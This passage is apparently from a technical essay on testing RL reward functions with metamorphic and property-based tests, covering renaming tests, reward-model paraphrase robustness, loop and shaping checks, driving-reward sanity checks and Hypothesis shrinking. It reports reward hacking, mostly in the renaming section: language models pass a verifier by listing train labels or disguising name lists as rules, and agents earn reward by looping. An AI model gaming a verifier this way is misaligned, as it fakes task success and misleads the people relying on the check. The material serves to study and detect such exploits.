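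If a tester wrongly assumes a symmetry, the resulting false alarms waste some time. The same mistake can do more damage in a training method that has the symmetry built in. Chang and colleagues prove that an error in a single step can spread to the estimated values of other states and grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. For a typical γ of 0.99, that factor is 100.

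### Isomorphic Perturbation Testing

Renaming things shouldn't change the reward either. Ravindran calls two decision processes isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their states and actions. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the answers of language models. Each task in the paper describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." The same rule can be written in many ways, so the usual verifier runs the rule on the trains in the task and checks whether the labels come out right, rather than comparing the text with a reference answer.

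A model can satisfy that verifier without finding a rule by listing the label of each train, such as train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. Isomorphic Perturbation Testing runs the same answer on a second copy of the task, where the trains and cars have new names but keep their colors, lengths and other attributes. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because the names in it no longer exist. The method counts an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed copy.

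The method changes the names in the task but not in the answer. If it changed both, an answer that merely lists names would pass again, and the comparison would only show whether the verifier handles names consistently. The relation therefore requires that the model's answer not depend on arbitrary names. A violation also exposes a false positive in the ordinary verifier.

Some shortcuts were harder to recognize than a plain list. GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions checked whether a train had one of several cars identified by name. A filter that rejected plain lists would have missed this rule, but renaming exposes both kinds of shortcut.

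Helff and colleagues gave 16 models or model settings the same 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table counts the shortcuts, and its last column gives the share of hard tasks for which the model's answer survived renaming.

| Model | Basic and easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
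| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 came from the medium and hard tiers, and GPT-5 nano produced 368. A verifier that checked only the labels would have passed about 77 percent of the hard tasks for GPT-5 nano, which actually solved 3 percent, and about 50 percent for GPT-5.

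More reasoning effort brought more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. The paper suggests that models may use the extra computation to find weaknesses in the verifier. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of hard tasks that GPT-5 mini really solved also rose, from 8 to 44 percent.

The paper links shortcuts to RLVR, the training on verifier rewards described earlier, because none of the eight models without it took any. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models with RLVR training also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training than OLMo-3 32B, took 13 shortcuts. This suggests that the amount of RLVR matters, but it is a single comparison.

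Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the verifier that used renamed tasks. They tracked both scores in both runs, on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run rewarded by the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until around step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the score on renamed tasks leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, but the two runs differed only in the verifier, so it shows that training with a verifier that misses shortcuts can cause a model to learn them.

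It also shows that a metamorphic relation can become part of the reward. A model can then learn to exploit the relation, as it can any other reward. If the new names were predictable, a model could list the trains under both their old and new names and pass both checks, so the names should be random and hidden from the model. Renaming also can't catch a list that identifies each train by its attributes, such as "the one with two short blue cars and a long red one," because such a list passes whatever the trains are called. Only testing on trains that were not in the task would catch it.

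### Rewriting the input to a learned reward model

Some reward functions are neural networks trained to predict how good people would find an answer. A tester can't find a missing term by reading such a network, but can change the wording of its input and check whether the score changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of rewriting to questions that each came with a better and a worse answer. They applied most changes to both answers and checked whether the model still preferred the better one. Comparing exact scores would have been unfair because some changes, such as putting quotation marks around an answer, might justify a slightly lower score.

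All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy, and on some rewrites they did worse than chance. In the math questions, the better answer always had its result in a box and the worse one had it under a heading. Swapping these formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, so the model had been relying partly on the box. A policy trained on this reward model could learn to rely on the box too.

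*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that score a robot's progress toward a written goal from 1 to 5. The study kept each of 2,390 recordings fixed and reworded the goal, using 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models screened the paraphrases for changes of meaning, which would have caused false alarms. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, this screening caught 24 of the 25 that people had objected to.

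The hardest rewrites turned an instruction into a description of the finished state, or the reverse. With these rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61 percent of the recordings both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5), depending on the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this for 16 percent of the recordings, and RoboReward-4B, a small model trained specifically to score robots, did it for 9 percent. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help.

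A model can score consistently and still be inaccurate. When the rewrites only replaced words with synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on only 5 percent of the recordings, but its scores were off by an average of one point. Inconsistency also causes harm that average error doesn't capture. Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of 20 recordings, whose true scores averaged 3.16. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error on the hardest rewrites, but the recordings they picked had average true scores of 3.22 and 3.98, respectively.

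Both groups also trained models to satisfy the relation. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On difficult chat questions, this cut the loss of accuracy under rewriting from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on the original questions from 70.6 to 66.4 percent. The penalty also helped with kinds of rewriting not used in training. Jeung and colleagues penalized the spread of scores across paraphrases, and contradictions on the hardest rewrites fell from 20 to 6 percent in a small model. Their training also used the correct scores, and the comparison appears to be with the model before any such training, so some of the improvement may come from the scores rather than the penalty.

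## Relations of order: progress, loops and preferences

The effort-sign and clipped-progress programs pass every symmetry test, but both fail another kind of metamorphic test, which checks that the better of two outcomes receives a higher reward.

### Monotonicity

A reward is monotonic in some quantity if increasing that quantity, all else equal, never moves the reward in the wrong direction. In the room example, getting closer to the goal must not lower the reward, and using more effort must not raise it.

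The correct program fails a test of the effort rule that takes a random step, doubles the force and checks that the reward doesn't rise. From (8, 0), the action (−0.5, 0) earns 5 − 0.025 = 4.975, while (−1, 0) earns 9.9. Doubling the force also doubles the progress, which adds far more to the reward than the extra effort subtracts.

The tester can separate the two at a wall. An agent at the right-hand wall that pushes to the right stays where it is, however hard it pushes:

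```python
def check_push(y, weak, strong):               # 0 <= weak < strong <= 1
    s = (10, y)                                # at the right-hand wall
    r_weak, _ = reward(s, (weak, 0), s)        # source case
    r_strong, _ = reward(s, (strong, 0), s)    # follow-up case
    assert r_strong < r_weak
```

Under the intended formula, pushing with half force earns −0.025 and pushing with full force earns −0.1. The effort-sign program fails because it reverses this order, giving +0.025 and +0.1. The positive return of an agent pushing into a corner already exposed this bug, but checking for a positive return stops working if the designer adds a constant reward to every step, like the Humanoid's 5 points for staying upright. Comparing two pushes still works because the constant cancels out.

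The assertion uses "less than" rather than "less than or equal to". If the agent pushes upward against the top wall, the one-axis program returns 0 for every force, so it fails the strict test but would pass the weaker one.

Tests of progress can also use either a strict rule, that the step ending closer to the goal must earn more, or a weak rule, that it must not earn less. To keep the effort equal, the tester can compare an action with the same action turned by 90 degrees, starting from the same position. In about a quarter of random pairs, both steps lead away from the goal, and the clipped-progress program gives them the same reward. The strict rule finds this bug almost at once, but the weak rule misses it. However, strict rules cause false alarms where the designer wants the reward to be flat. For example, the Humanoid's healthy reward is the same at every torso height between 1 and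 2 meters.

Holding all else equal is harder with a robot. A larger torque changes its speed, its posture and the force of its next landing, and few robots have anything like the wall. One solution is to take a recorded step, change only the action and pass the edited step directly to the reward function. The simulator could never produce such a step, but an effort penalty computed from the action should still grow with the size of the action. This doesn't work for quantities that the program reads from the simulator, such as contact forces.

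Another solution is to describe a whole attempt by a few totals. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* to learn a reward function from preferences. For a task about pandemic rules, the totals might include the number of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. They create imagined attempts by drawing totals at random from plausible ranges, then ask which of two attempts is better. They use only pairs that differ in at most two totals, which they expected to be easier to judge.

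A tester can reuse this generator. A pair of attempts that differs in one total gives a monotonicity test. If the pair differs in two totals, such as fewer critical cases under a stricter lockdown, someone has to decide which attempt is better. Many of the imagined attempts could never happen. The test also covers only the weights that combine the totals, so it can't find a bug in the code that computes a total from the states.

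### Closed loops

The progress term in the room has a useful mathematical structure. Let Φ(s) = −10d(s), so that Φ rises as the agent approaches the goal. The progress reward for a step is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s). When the agent walks from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s_T, the intermediate values cancel:

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the walk ends where it began, the sum is zero. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a function like Φ to a topographic map. A hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended, whatever the route.

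Any closed loop that stays outside the goal should therefore earn nothing for progress and lose a little for effort. The shortest loop is one step out and one step back:

```python
def check_loop(s, a):                          # skip steps that touch the goal
    s2 = move(s, a)
    back = (s[0] - s2[0], s[1] - s2[1])        # undo the actual movement
    r_out, _ = reward(s, a, s2)
    r_back, _ = reward(s2, back, s)
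    assert r_out + r_back <= 1e-9
```

The code reverses the agent's actual movement rather than its action, because a wall may have cut the movement short. For an agent that shuttles between (8, 0) and (7, 0), the rewards are as follows:

| | Intended | Effort-sign | Clipped-progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step toward the goal | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Step back | −10.1 | −9.9 | −0.1 |
| Round trip | −0.2 | +0.2 | +9.8 |
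| 500 round trips | −100 | +100 | +4,900 |

In the clipped-progress program, neither step looks suspicious by itself, because the reward of 9.9 is correct and the step back still gets a negative reward. The bug is visible only in the sum of the two rewards, and about 99 percent of random steps expose it. The exceptions run almost at right angles to the direction of the goal, so the effort outweighs the tiny progress. The effort-sign program fails for every action except standing still.

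In the clipped-progress program, an episode of pacing earns at least 20 times as much as a direct walk to the goal. Pacing along a diagonal earns even more because diagonal steps are longer: 13.74 per round trip, or about 6,870 per episode.

Out-and-back trips miss some errors. If a program gave a bonus for circling the goal counterclockwise and an equal penalty for circling clockwise, the two would cancel over an out-and-back trip. A loop all the way around the goal would expose the bonus, so the generator should also produce loops with three or more corners.

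Testing loops of every shape is equivalent to testing whether a term has the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the term sums to zero around every loop in the room, its sum along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends. We can therefore define Φ(s) as the sum along any path from a fixed starting point to s, and the term for a step from s to s′ equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

### Bicycles, soccer and mazes

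Learning systems have exploited loops like these since at least the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent received a reward for moving toward the goal and learned to ride in small circles without ever arriving. A circle ends where it began, so the agent gains from it only if it loses less reward riding away from the goal than it receives riding toward it. The same paper describes a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, a loop in which the robot touches the ball, moves back and touches it again.

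*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested the clipped bonus in a controlled experiment. An agent had to cross a small grid through a single opening in a line of wall or lava, and reaching the goal gave at most 1 point. The bonus was max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), with Φ based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which is the clipped-progress bug on another scale. The paper proves that any loop along which Φ changes yields a positive total bonus, equal to half the sum of the absolute changes in Φ.

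None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. The trained agents looped in nearly every episode and collected about 11 points in bonuses per episode that ran out of time. When the researchers used the same distance without clipping, in a form described below, 17 of 20 runs learned the task at least partly, so the clipping caused the failure.

Training for language models can also include a progress reward. *COBALT* (2026) trains models to write a program over several attempts, and part of the reward is

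0.1 × (pass rate of the new program − best pass rate so far)

The pass rate is the share of test cases that the program passes. The formula compares each attempt's pass rate with the best earlier one, so a model gains nothing by breaking a working program and then repairing it. If the formula compared each attempt with the previous one and ignored declines, each repair would earn a reward. In preliminary work, the researchers found a related exploit when they used the pass rate itself as the correctness reward. Models learned to keep producing partly correct programs, so the researchers replaced that reward with a staged one.

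### Potential-based shaping

The progress term in the room is an example of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide an agent toward a goal it would otherwise seldom reach. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which extra rewards are safe to add. Their form includes the discount factor γ:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) summarizes the result that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it.

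The proof relies on the same cancellation as before. Discounting multiplies the extra reward at step t by γᵗ, and the sum over an episode becomes

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts from s₀ and finishes the episode collects this same extra reward, so it can't change which policy is best. Wiewiora adds that for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's estimates of future reward at different values, which can make learning faster or slower.

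Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without knowledge of how the environment works and what else it rewards, no other form of shaping can guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Other forms can still be harmless in some tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. The loop test requires a sum of at most zero, rather than exactly zero, to allow for terms like the effort penalty in the room, which isn't potential-based but expresses something the designer wants.

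With discounting, the correct sum around a loop of L steps from s₀ is no longer zero but (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is positive if Φ(s₀) is negative. An agent that stands still for L steps earns the same amount. The general loop test therefore checks that a loop doesn't earn more than waiting in place for the same number of steps.

The test can also reveal a mismatch between the reward and the training algorithm. The room's formula leaves γ out of the progress term, which is correct if training adds up rewards without discounting. If training uses γ = 0.99 instead, an agent that walks eight steps toward the goal from (8.6, 0) and eight steps back collects the progress rewards early and the penalties late. After discounting and subtracting effort, the loop returns about 4.5, while standing still returns 0. This gain is harmless here because repeating the loop forever returns about 30 and walking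 to the goal returns more than 170, but it might not be harmless if the bonus for arriving were smaller.

A tester who ignores discounting can also raise a false alarm. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, 3 of 10 runs with a potential based on the shortest path got stuck in loops. In those runs, the undiscounted total was between 2.5 and 2.8 points for an episode that ran out of time and about 2.1 for one that reached the goal. The theorem concerns discounted returns, under which reaching the goal was still better. To test whether the undiscounted totals explained the loops, the researchers shifted the potential to penalize waiting. Two of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

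Comparing single steps can mislead a tester in a similar way. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so the potential there must be zero, which is higher than anywhere on the path. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 in shaping, while the best step toward the goal earned about 0.12. A test that required the safer step to earn more would fail, even though the shaping adds the same discounted total whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal. The failure would still be informative, because the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that an agent will behave well while it is learning. Early in training, 53 percent of episodes ended in lava with this shaping, compared with 23 percent without it.

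### The crash and the parked car

For many tasks, people find it easier to compare whole trajectories than single steps. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied 10 closely, mostly by writing to the authors for missing details, and could calculate returns for 9.

The main test by Knox and colleagues compares a trajectory in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but 7 of the 9 reward functions gave the crash a higher return. Knox and colleagues calculated the returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would often make the result worse, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive.

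A reward function can pass this test and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure how many, Knox and colleagues add a successful trip and look for the success rate p at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. With G for the return,

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

At that rate, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash. The crashed trip covers half the distance, so

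kilometers per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometer and subtracts 60 for a crash. On a 10-kilometer trip, success earns 100, a crash halfway earns 50 − 60 = −10, and staying parked earns 0. This reward function passes the first test. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 1/11. That is one success for every ten crashes, or one crash every 6 kilometers. Any policy that crashes less often than that earns more on average by driving than by staying parked.

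For rewards of this simple type, the formula reduces to the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometer, regardless of trip length. At 10 points per kilometer, a designer who wants a million kilometers between crashes would need a penalty of 10 million points, so a penalty that looks large can still be far too small.

None of the 9 reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest one gave a higher return for driving than for staying parked when the policy crashed 2,000 times as often as such a teenager. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol, but the gap is too large for the details to matter. One of the 9 papers was about a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

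One objection is that a realistic crash penalty could stop the car from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it would correctly learn to stay parked and might never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or can use careful shaping. They also point out that a lenient penalty solves the problem only for a while, because the right level of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. They suggest setting the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it step by step to the true level, so that the final reward function still reflects what the designer wants.

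These two tests belong to a list of eight sanity checks. Most of the others require a person to examine the reward function. One is to look for shaping that has no safety guarantee. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Of the 8 such papers that the researchers examined closely, none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. Other checks are to look for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice, and for loopholes that a trained policy has already found. Two more warning signs on the list are an incomplete description of the task and a reward function tuned by trial and error until the agent behaved well. All 8 research groups that described their design process had tuned their reward function this way.

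### Generating pairs of trajectories

Knox and colleagues chose their trajectories by hand, and a single pair can miss a bug. The reward function with 10 points per kilometer and a crash penalty of 60 correctly ranks a crash halfway through a 10-kilometer trip below staying parked. But a crash after 9 kilometers earns 90 − 60 = 30 and wrongly ranks above staying parked, as does a crash halfway through a 20-kilometer trip, which earns 40. A generator that varies the trip length and crash point would quickly find such failures.

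The general method is to damage a good trajectory, so the tester knows which of the two versions is better without asking anyone. Knox and colleagues describe the reverse for investigating bad behavior after training. They take a trajectory that contains the behavior, change it as little as possible to remove it, and check whether the return goes up.

In the room, the direct walk from (8, 0) to the goal earns 179.2 under the intended reward. Adding a detour of one step back and forth lowers the return to 179.0. In the clipped-progress program, the walk with the detour earns 189.0, more than the direct walk. In the effort-sign program, the detour raises the return from 180.8 to 181.0. A tester can insert the detour at any point in any successful walk, so the supply of test pairs is practically unlimited.

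Damaging the middle of a trajectory again makes it hard to keep all else equal. If the tester adds a two-second pause to a recorded drive, the other cars move on, and the rest of the recording no longer fits the traffic. Replacing the end of the trajectory avoids this, because nothing comes after it. The tester must also be sure that the change makes the trajectory worse, since a random pause that wastes time on an empty road may be right at a crosswalk.

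### Ranking tests for machine-written rewards

Language models can write many candidate reward functions quickly from a description of the task. Training an agent on each candidate takes a lot of compute, so a quick test that rejects bad ones is valuable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that such a test is needed. They asked Gemini 3 to write reward functions for controlling a pandemic, giving insulin to diabetes patients and driving in traffic. They then compared each function's ranking of 500 trajectories with the true reward function's ranking. Even when given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote code that ranked the trajectories no better than code it wrote without any description.

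The true reward is available only in such experiments. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced it with preferences from a model that watched a racing game. Their system writes ten reward functions per round and trains agents on the five that agree best with the preferences collected so far. The agreement score runs from −1 to 1:

score = (2 × number of agreements − number of preferences) / number of preferences

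The preferences matched those of people familiar with the game 74 percent of the time, close to the 79 percent rate at which people matched each other. But the score predicted which reward function would train the better agent only after about 100 preferences. The main experiments collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, so the researchers concluded that the filter had probably helped little. A generator of damaged trajectories could easily produce 100 comparisons without a judge, but they would cover only mistakes that the tester thought of.

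Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, base their preferences on task success, ranking successful trajectories above failed ones. Their system, CARD, trains an agent on the first reward function and keeps the resulting trajectories. When the language model revises the code, CARD checks whether the new version ranks the successes above the failures. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training and sends the code back for another revision. On 10 of 12 robot tasks, the final reward functions did about as well as expert-written ones or better. In a smaller comparison on three tasks, performance was worse when the language model didn't receive feedback from this ranking test.

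CARD compares the average reward per step rather than the total. Sun and colleagues chose the average because an episode often ends at success, so a failed attempt lasts longer and may collect more reward just because it is longer. Ma and colleagues also use averages, because their trajectories differ in length. But training maximizes the total return, so a long failure that collects more reward than a short success is an exploit that the test should report.

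Averaging reward per step can hide the bug in the clipped-progress program. A direct walk from (8, 0) earns 179.2 in eight steps, or 22.4 per step, while pacing for 1,000 steps earns 4,900, or 4.9 per step. The program passes a ranking test that compares averages, because the walk's average is much higher. But pacing has the higher total, and also the higher discounted return for γ = 0.99, at about 490 compared with 170 for the walk. A ranking test that uses the same kind of return as the training algorithm would catch the bug, as long as the failed trajectories include one with pacing.

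## Generating test inputs and shrinking failures

Every test described so far can catch a bug only if its inputs trigger the bug. The generator has to supply inputs that an agent could encounter, including unusual ones, and the testing tool has to reduce a failing input to one that a person can understand.

### One test from start to finish

Testing tools come with generators for simple values such as numbers, and testers combine these into generators for larger inputs. In Hypothesis, the Python library, the quarter-turn test for the room needs only a few lines around the `check_turn` function:

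```python
from hypothesis import assume, given, strategies as st

position = st.tuples(st.floats(-10, 10), st.floats(-10, 10))
action = st.tuples(st.floats(-1, 1), st.floats(-1, 1))

@given(position, action)
def test_turn(s, a):
    assume(distance(s) > 0.5)      # the episode ends at the goal
    check_turn(s, a)
```

Here `st.floats` generates a number within a range, and `st.tuples` combines two such generators into one that produces pairs. The `assume` line discards any case that starts inside the goal.

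The tool draws a position and an action, runs the test, and repeats until a case fails or it reaches a limit. The default limit is 100 cases, according to Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings*. An older edition of the Hypothesis documentation says that this number suits tests that developers run regularly, and that tens of thousands of cases are reasonable for a one-off test. In SymPy, an algebra library, Hypothesis found some new bugs only after several million cases. A hand-written reward function is often a few lines of arithmetic, so running a million cases is practical.

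Many bugs appear only at the ends of an input's allowed range, where uniform random draws rarely land. Testing tools therefore draw special values, such as 0 and the two endpoints, more often than a uniform draw would. In a sample run from the Hypothesis documentation, the integer generator draws 0, −18,588, −672,780,074 and 32,616. A uniform draw over such a wide range would almost never produce 0.

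In the room, the total reward of the effort-sign program exceeds its upper bound in about one random step in 70,000, because this requires nearly full force on both axes. If a tenth of the force values are exactly 1 or −1, the rate rises to about one in 1,100. Special values are less useful for the quarter-turn test, which exposes the one-axis bug only if the two force components differ in magnitude. If a generator drew only −1, 0 and 1, the components would have equal magnitude in five of the nine possible actions, so generators should mix special values with ordinary ones.

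When a test discards a case, Hypothesis draws another and doesn't count the discarded one toward the limit. A test that accepts only even integers therefore runs about 200 times to get 100 valid cases. The code above discards few cases, because the goal covers only 0.2 percent of the floor. But a tester who wants to check the bonus would need about 51,000 uniform draws to get 100 positions inside the goal. Hypothesis has health checks against this kind of waste. In Schemathesis, a tool that uses Hypothesis to test web services, a run aborts if it spends too much time filtering out invalid inputs. It is better to construct valid positions directly, by drawing an angle and a distance of at most 0.5 from the goal.

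After a failure, Hypothesis stops drawing new cases, looks for simpler cases that also fail, and reruns the simplest one it finds to confirm the failure. If that case passes the second time, the program is giving different results for the same input, which is a sign of a bug. Hypothesis can also save the failing case and replay it in later runs, so the tester can check that a fix works and that the bug doesn't return.

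### Shrinking

The first failing case is usually hard to read. Suppose the quarter-turn test fails on the one-axis program at position (−6.41, 2.93) with the action (−0.37, 0.82). In practice each number could have 17 digits, and the reader can't tell from them which numbers matter.

MacIver (2019) traces automatic shrinking to delta debugging, a method that removes parts of a failing sequence until removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear. Later versions of QuickCheck similarly shrink an input after generating it. Each type of input needs its own function that proposes simpler versions, so a tester who defines a new type usually has to write one.

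*Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) describes how Hypothesis avoids this work. A generator is an ordinary program that requests random bits, and the same bits always produce the same input. Hypothesis records the bits, deletes or changes some of them, and runs the generator again on the new sequence. If the resulting input still fails the test, Hypothesis keeps it and tries to simplify it further.

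Their example is a program that crashes on lopsided binary trees. The generator reads one bit at a time, where 1 creates a branch with two subtrees and 0 creates a leaf. The first crash comes from a tree generated from 25 bits. The shrinker edits these bits without using any information about the tree. Replacing a long stretch of bits with a shorter stretch of zeros turns a whole subtree into a leaf, and two such replacements reduce the sequence to 15 bits and then 7. Swapping two bits then gives 1010100, the simplest sequence that still causes the crash.

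Hypothesis ranks shorter sequences ahead of longer ones, and it orders sequences of the same length by the value at the first place where they differ, lowest first. Shorter sequences usually produce smaller inputs. For Csmith, a generator of random C programs, sequence length and program size had a correlation of 0.73.

Decimal numbers need special treatment. In a computer's standard encoding, the simplest positive number would be about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, which looks like a strange edge case in a bug report. Hypothesis uses its own encoding, in which the code for 9 is simply 9 and the code for 9.1 has 19 digits. A positive number therefore shrinks toward 1 if the failure allows it. For the failing pair from the room, shrinking could proceed like this:

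| Change | Position | Action | Source reward | Follow-up reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | (−6.41, 2.93) | (−0.37, 0.82) | −7.014 | −7.068 |
| First coordinate to 0 | (0, 2.93) | (−0.37, 0.82) | −8.396 | −8.449 |
| Second coordinate to 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.37, 0.82) | −8.586 | −8.640 |
| First force to 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.82) | −8.200 | −8.267 |
| Second force to 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −10.000 | −10.100 |

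The shrinker also rejects some changes. Setting both coordinates to 0 puts the agent inside the goal, so the test discards the case. Setting both forces to 0 makes the two rewards equal, so the test passes. In the final pair, the source case is a step straight up and the follow-up case is a step straight left. Their rewards differ by 0.1, the penalty for full force along one axis, so it is easy to see that the program doesn't penalize vertical effort.

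Rerunning the generator also keeps the inputs valid. A tool that shrank the old position, the action and the new position separately could produce an impossible step, such as a jump from (3, 0) to (1, 0) without any force. That step would fail the range rule even in the correct program. Hypothesis would recompute the new position from the old position and the action, so the step could not appear.

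A shrinker that changes one number at a time can get stuck. In the stray-bonus program, a failing step ends in the forgotten box, which is 0.02 wide. Changing any coordinate or force by more than that moves the end of the step out of the box, so the shrinker leaves the awkward numbers in place. The tester can fix this by having the generator draw the action and the new position, then calculate the old position from them. The action can then shrink to (0, 0), and the failure report shows the exploit, in which an agent stands still in the box and earns 100.

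No shrinker finds the simplest failing input every time. MacIver (2020) discusses an arithmetic test for which Hypothesis reported (5, 6, 5) on one run and (−114, −114, −26354) on another, although the simplest failing input was probably (0, 4, 0). He concluded that improving the shrinker wouldn't solve the problem.

The shrunk input also can't be simpler than the simplest input the generator can produce. MacIver and Donaldson collected C programs that triggered compiler bugs, with an average size of 1,964 bytes. Hypothesis reduced them to 812 bytes on average, while C-Reduce, a tool designed for C, reduced them to 120 bytes. Part of the gap comes from at least 410 bytes of standard code that the generator, Csmith, puts into every program. On a set of Python programs that averaged 417 bytes, both tools reduced the average to about 70 bytes.

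### States, random actions and recordings

The code for the room samples positions directly. This way of testing a reward function takes the least computation because it needs little or no simulation. It can also reach any part of the state space, including states that a policy might reach only late in training. For a robot, however, most random combinations of state values are physically impossible. A generated Humanoid might have one leg passing through the other, or register a strong contact force while in midair. If a rule fails on such a state, the tester has to find out whether the simulator could produce it. Some of these apparent false alarms deserve attention because physics simulators can enter strange states, and a policy may learn to reach them.

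Running the simulator with random actions avoids impossible states, but it takes more computing time and covers far fewer states. In Hopper, random actions produce many falls and almost no steady hopping, so they barely test whether the program rewards success correctly.

Recordings of real runs contain successes that random actions rarely produce. In the direct walk from (8, 0) to the goal, one step in eight earns the bonus, compared with about one in 510 random steps. The tester can mutate the recording, for example by shifting the last position slightly to check the bonus on both sides of the goal's edge. A fuzzer can automate this by keeping the mutations that reach new parts of the code.

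Getting the recordings takes the most effort, since someone has to control the agent, write a script or train a policy. Mutating the recordings can also cause false alarms by making their numbers inconsistent. If a simulation step lasts a hundredth of a second, moving a recorded position by 1 centimeter changes the implied speed by 1 meter per second. Loading the recorded state into the simulator and changing only the action keeps the numbers consistent, but requires running the simulator again.

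### Whole action sequences

Some reward bugs depend on what happened earlier, so no single step can reveal them. Stateful testing generates a sequence of operations, runs them in order and checks the rules along the way. For a reinforcement learning environment, the operations include actions, resets and changes of settings. The AntMaze bug, in which the program moved the goal before calculating the reward, appears only if the agent reaches the goal and the task continues. A failure to clear a counter from an earlier episode appears only after a reset.

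In the room, the rule "no positive return without progress" also applies to random sequences that never enter the goal. In the clipped-progress program, a random walk of 30 steps will usually break this rule if it ends farther from the goal than it started. Shrinking can then remove the unnecessary steps. The simplest failure has two steps. The agent moves up from (0, 1) to (0, 2) and back down, for a return of 9.8.

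How the generator builds a sequence affects how well the sequence shrinks. MacIver and Donaldson's list generator draws a bit before each element to decide whether the list continues. Removing that bit and the choices that generate the next element deletes only that element. If the generator drew the length first, the shrinker would have to lower the length and remove the matching element at the same time, which takes many more attempts.

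Random sequences rarely get far into a task because their steps tend to cancel out. In the room, the typical distance from the start after n random steps, ignoring the walls, is

√(2n/3)

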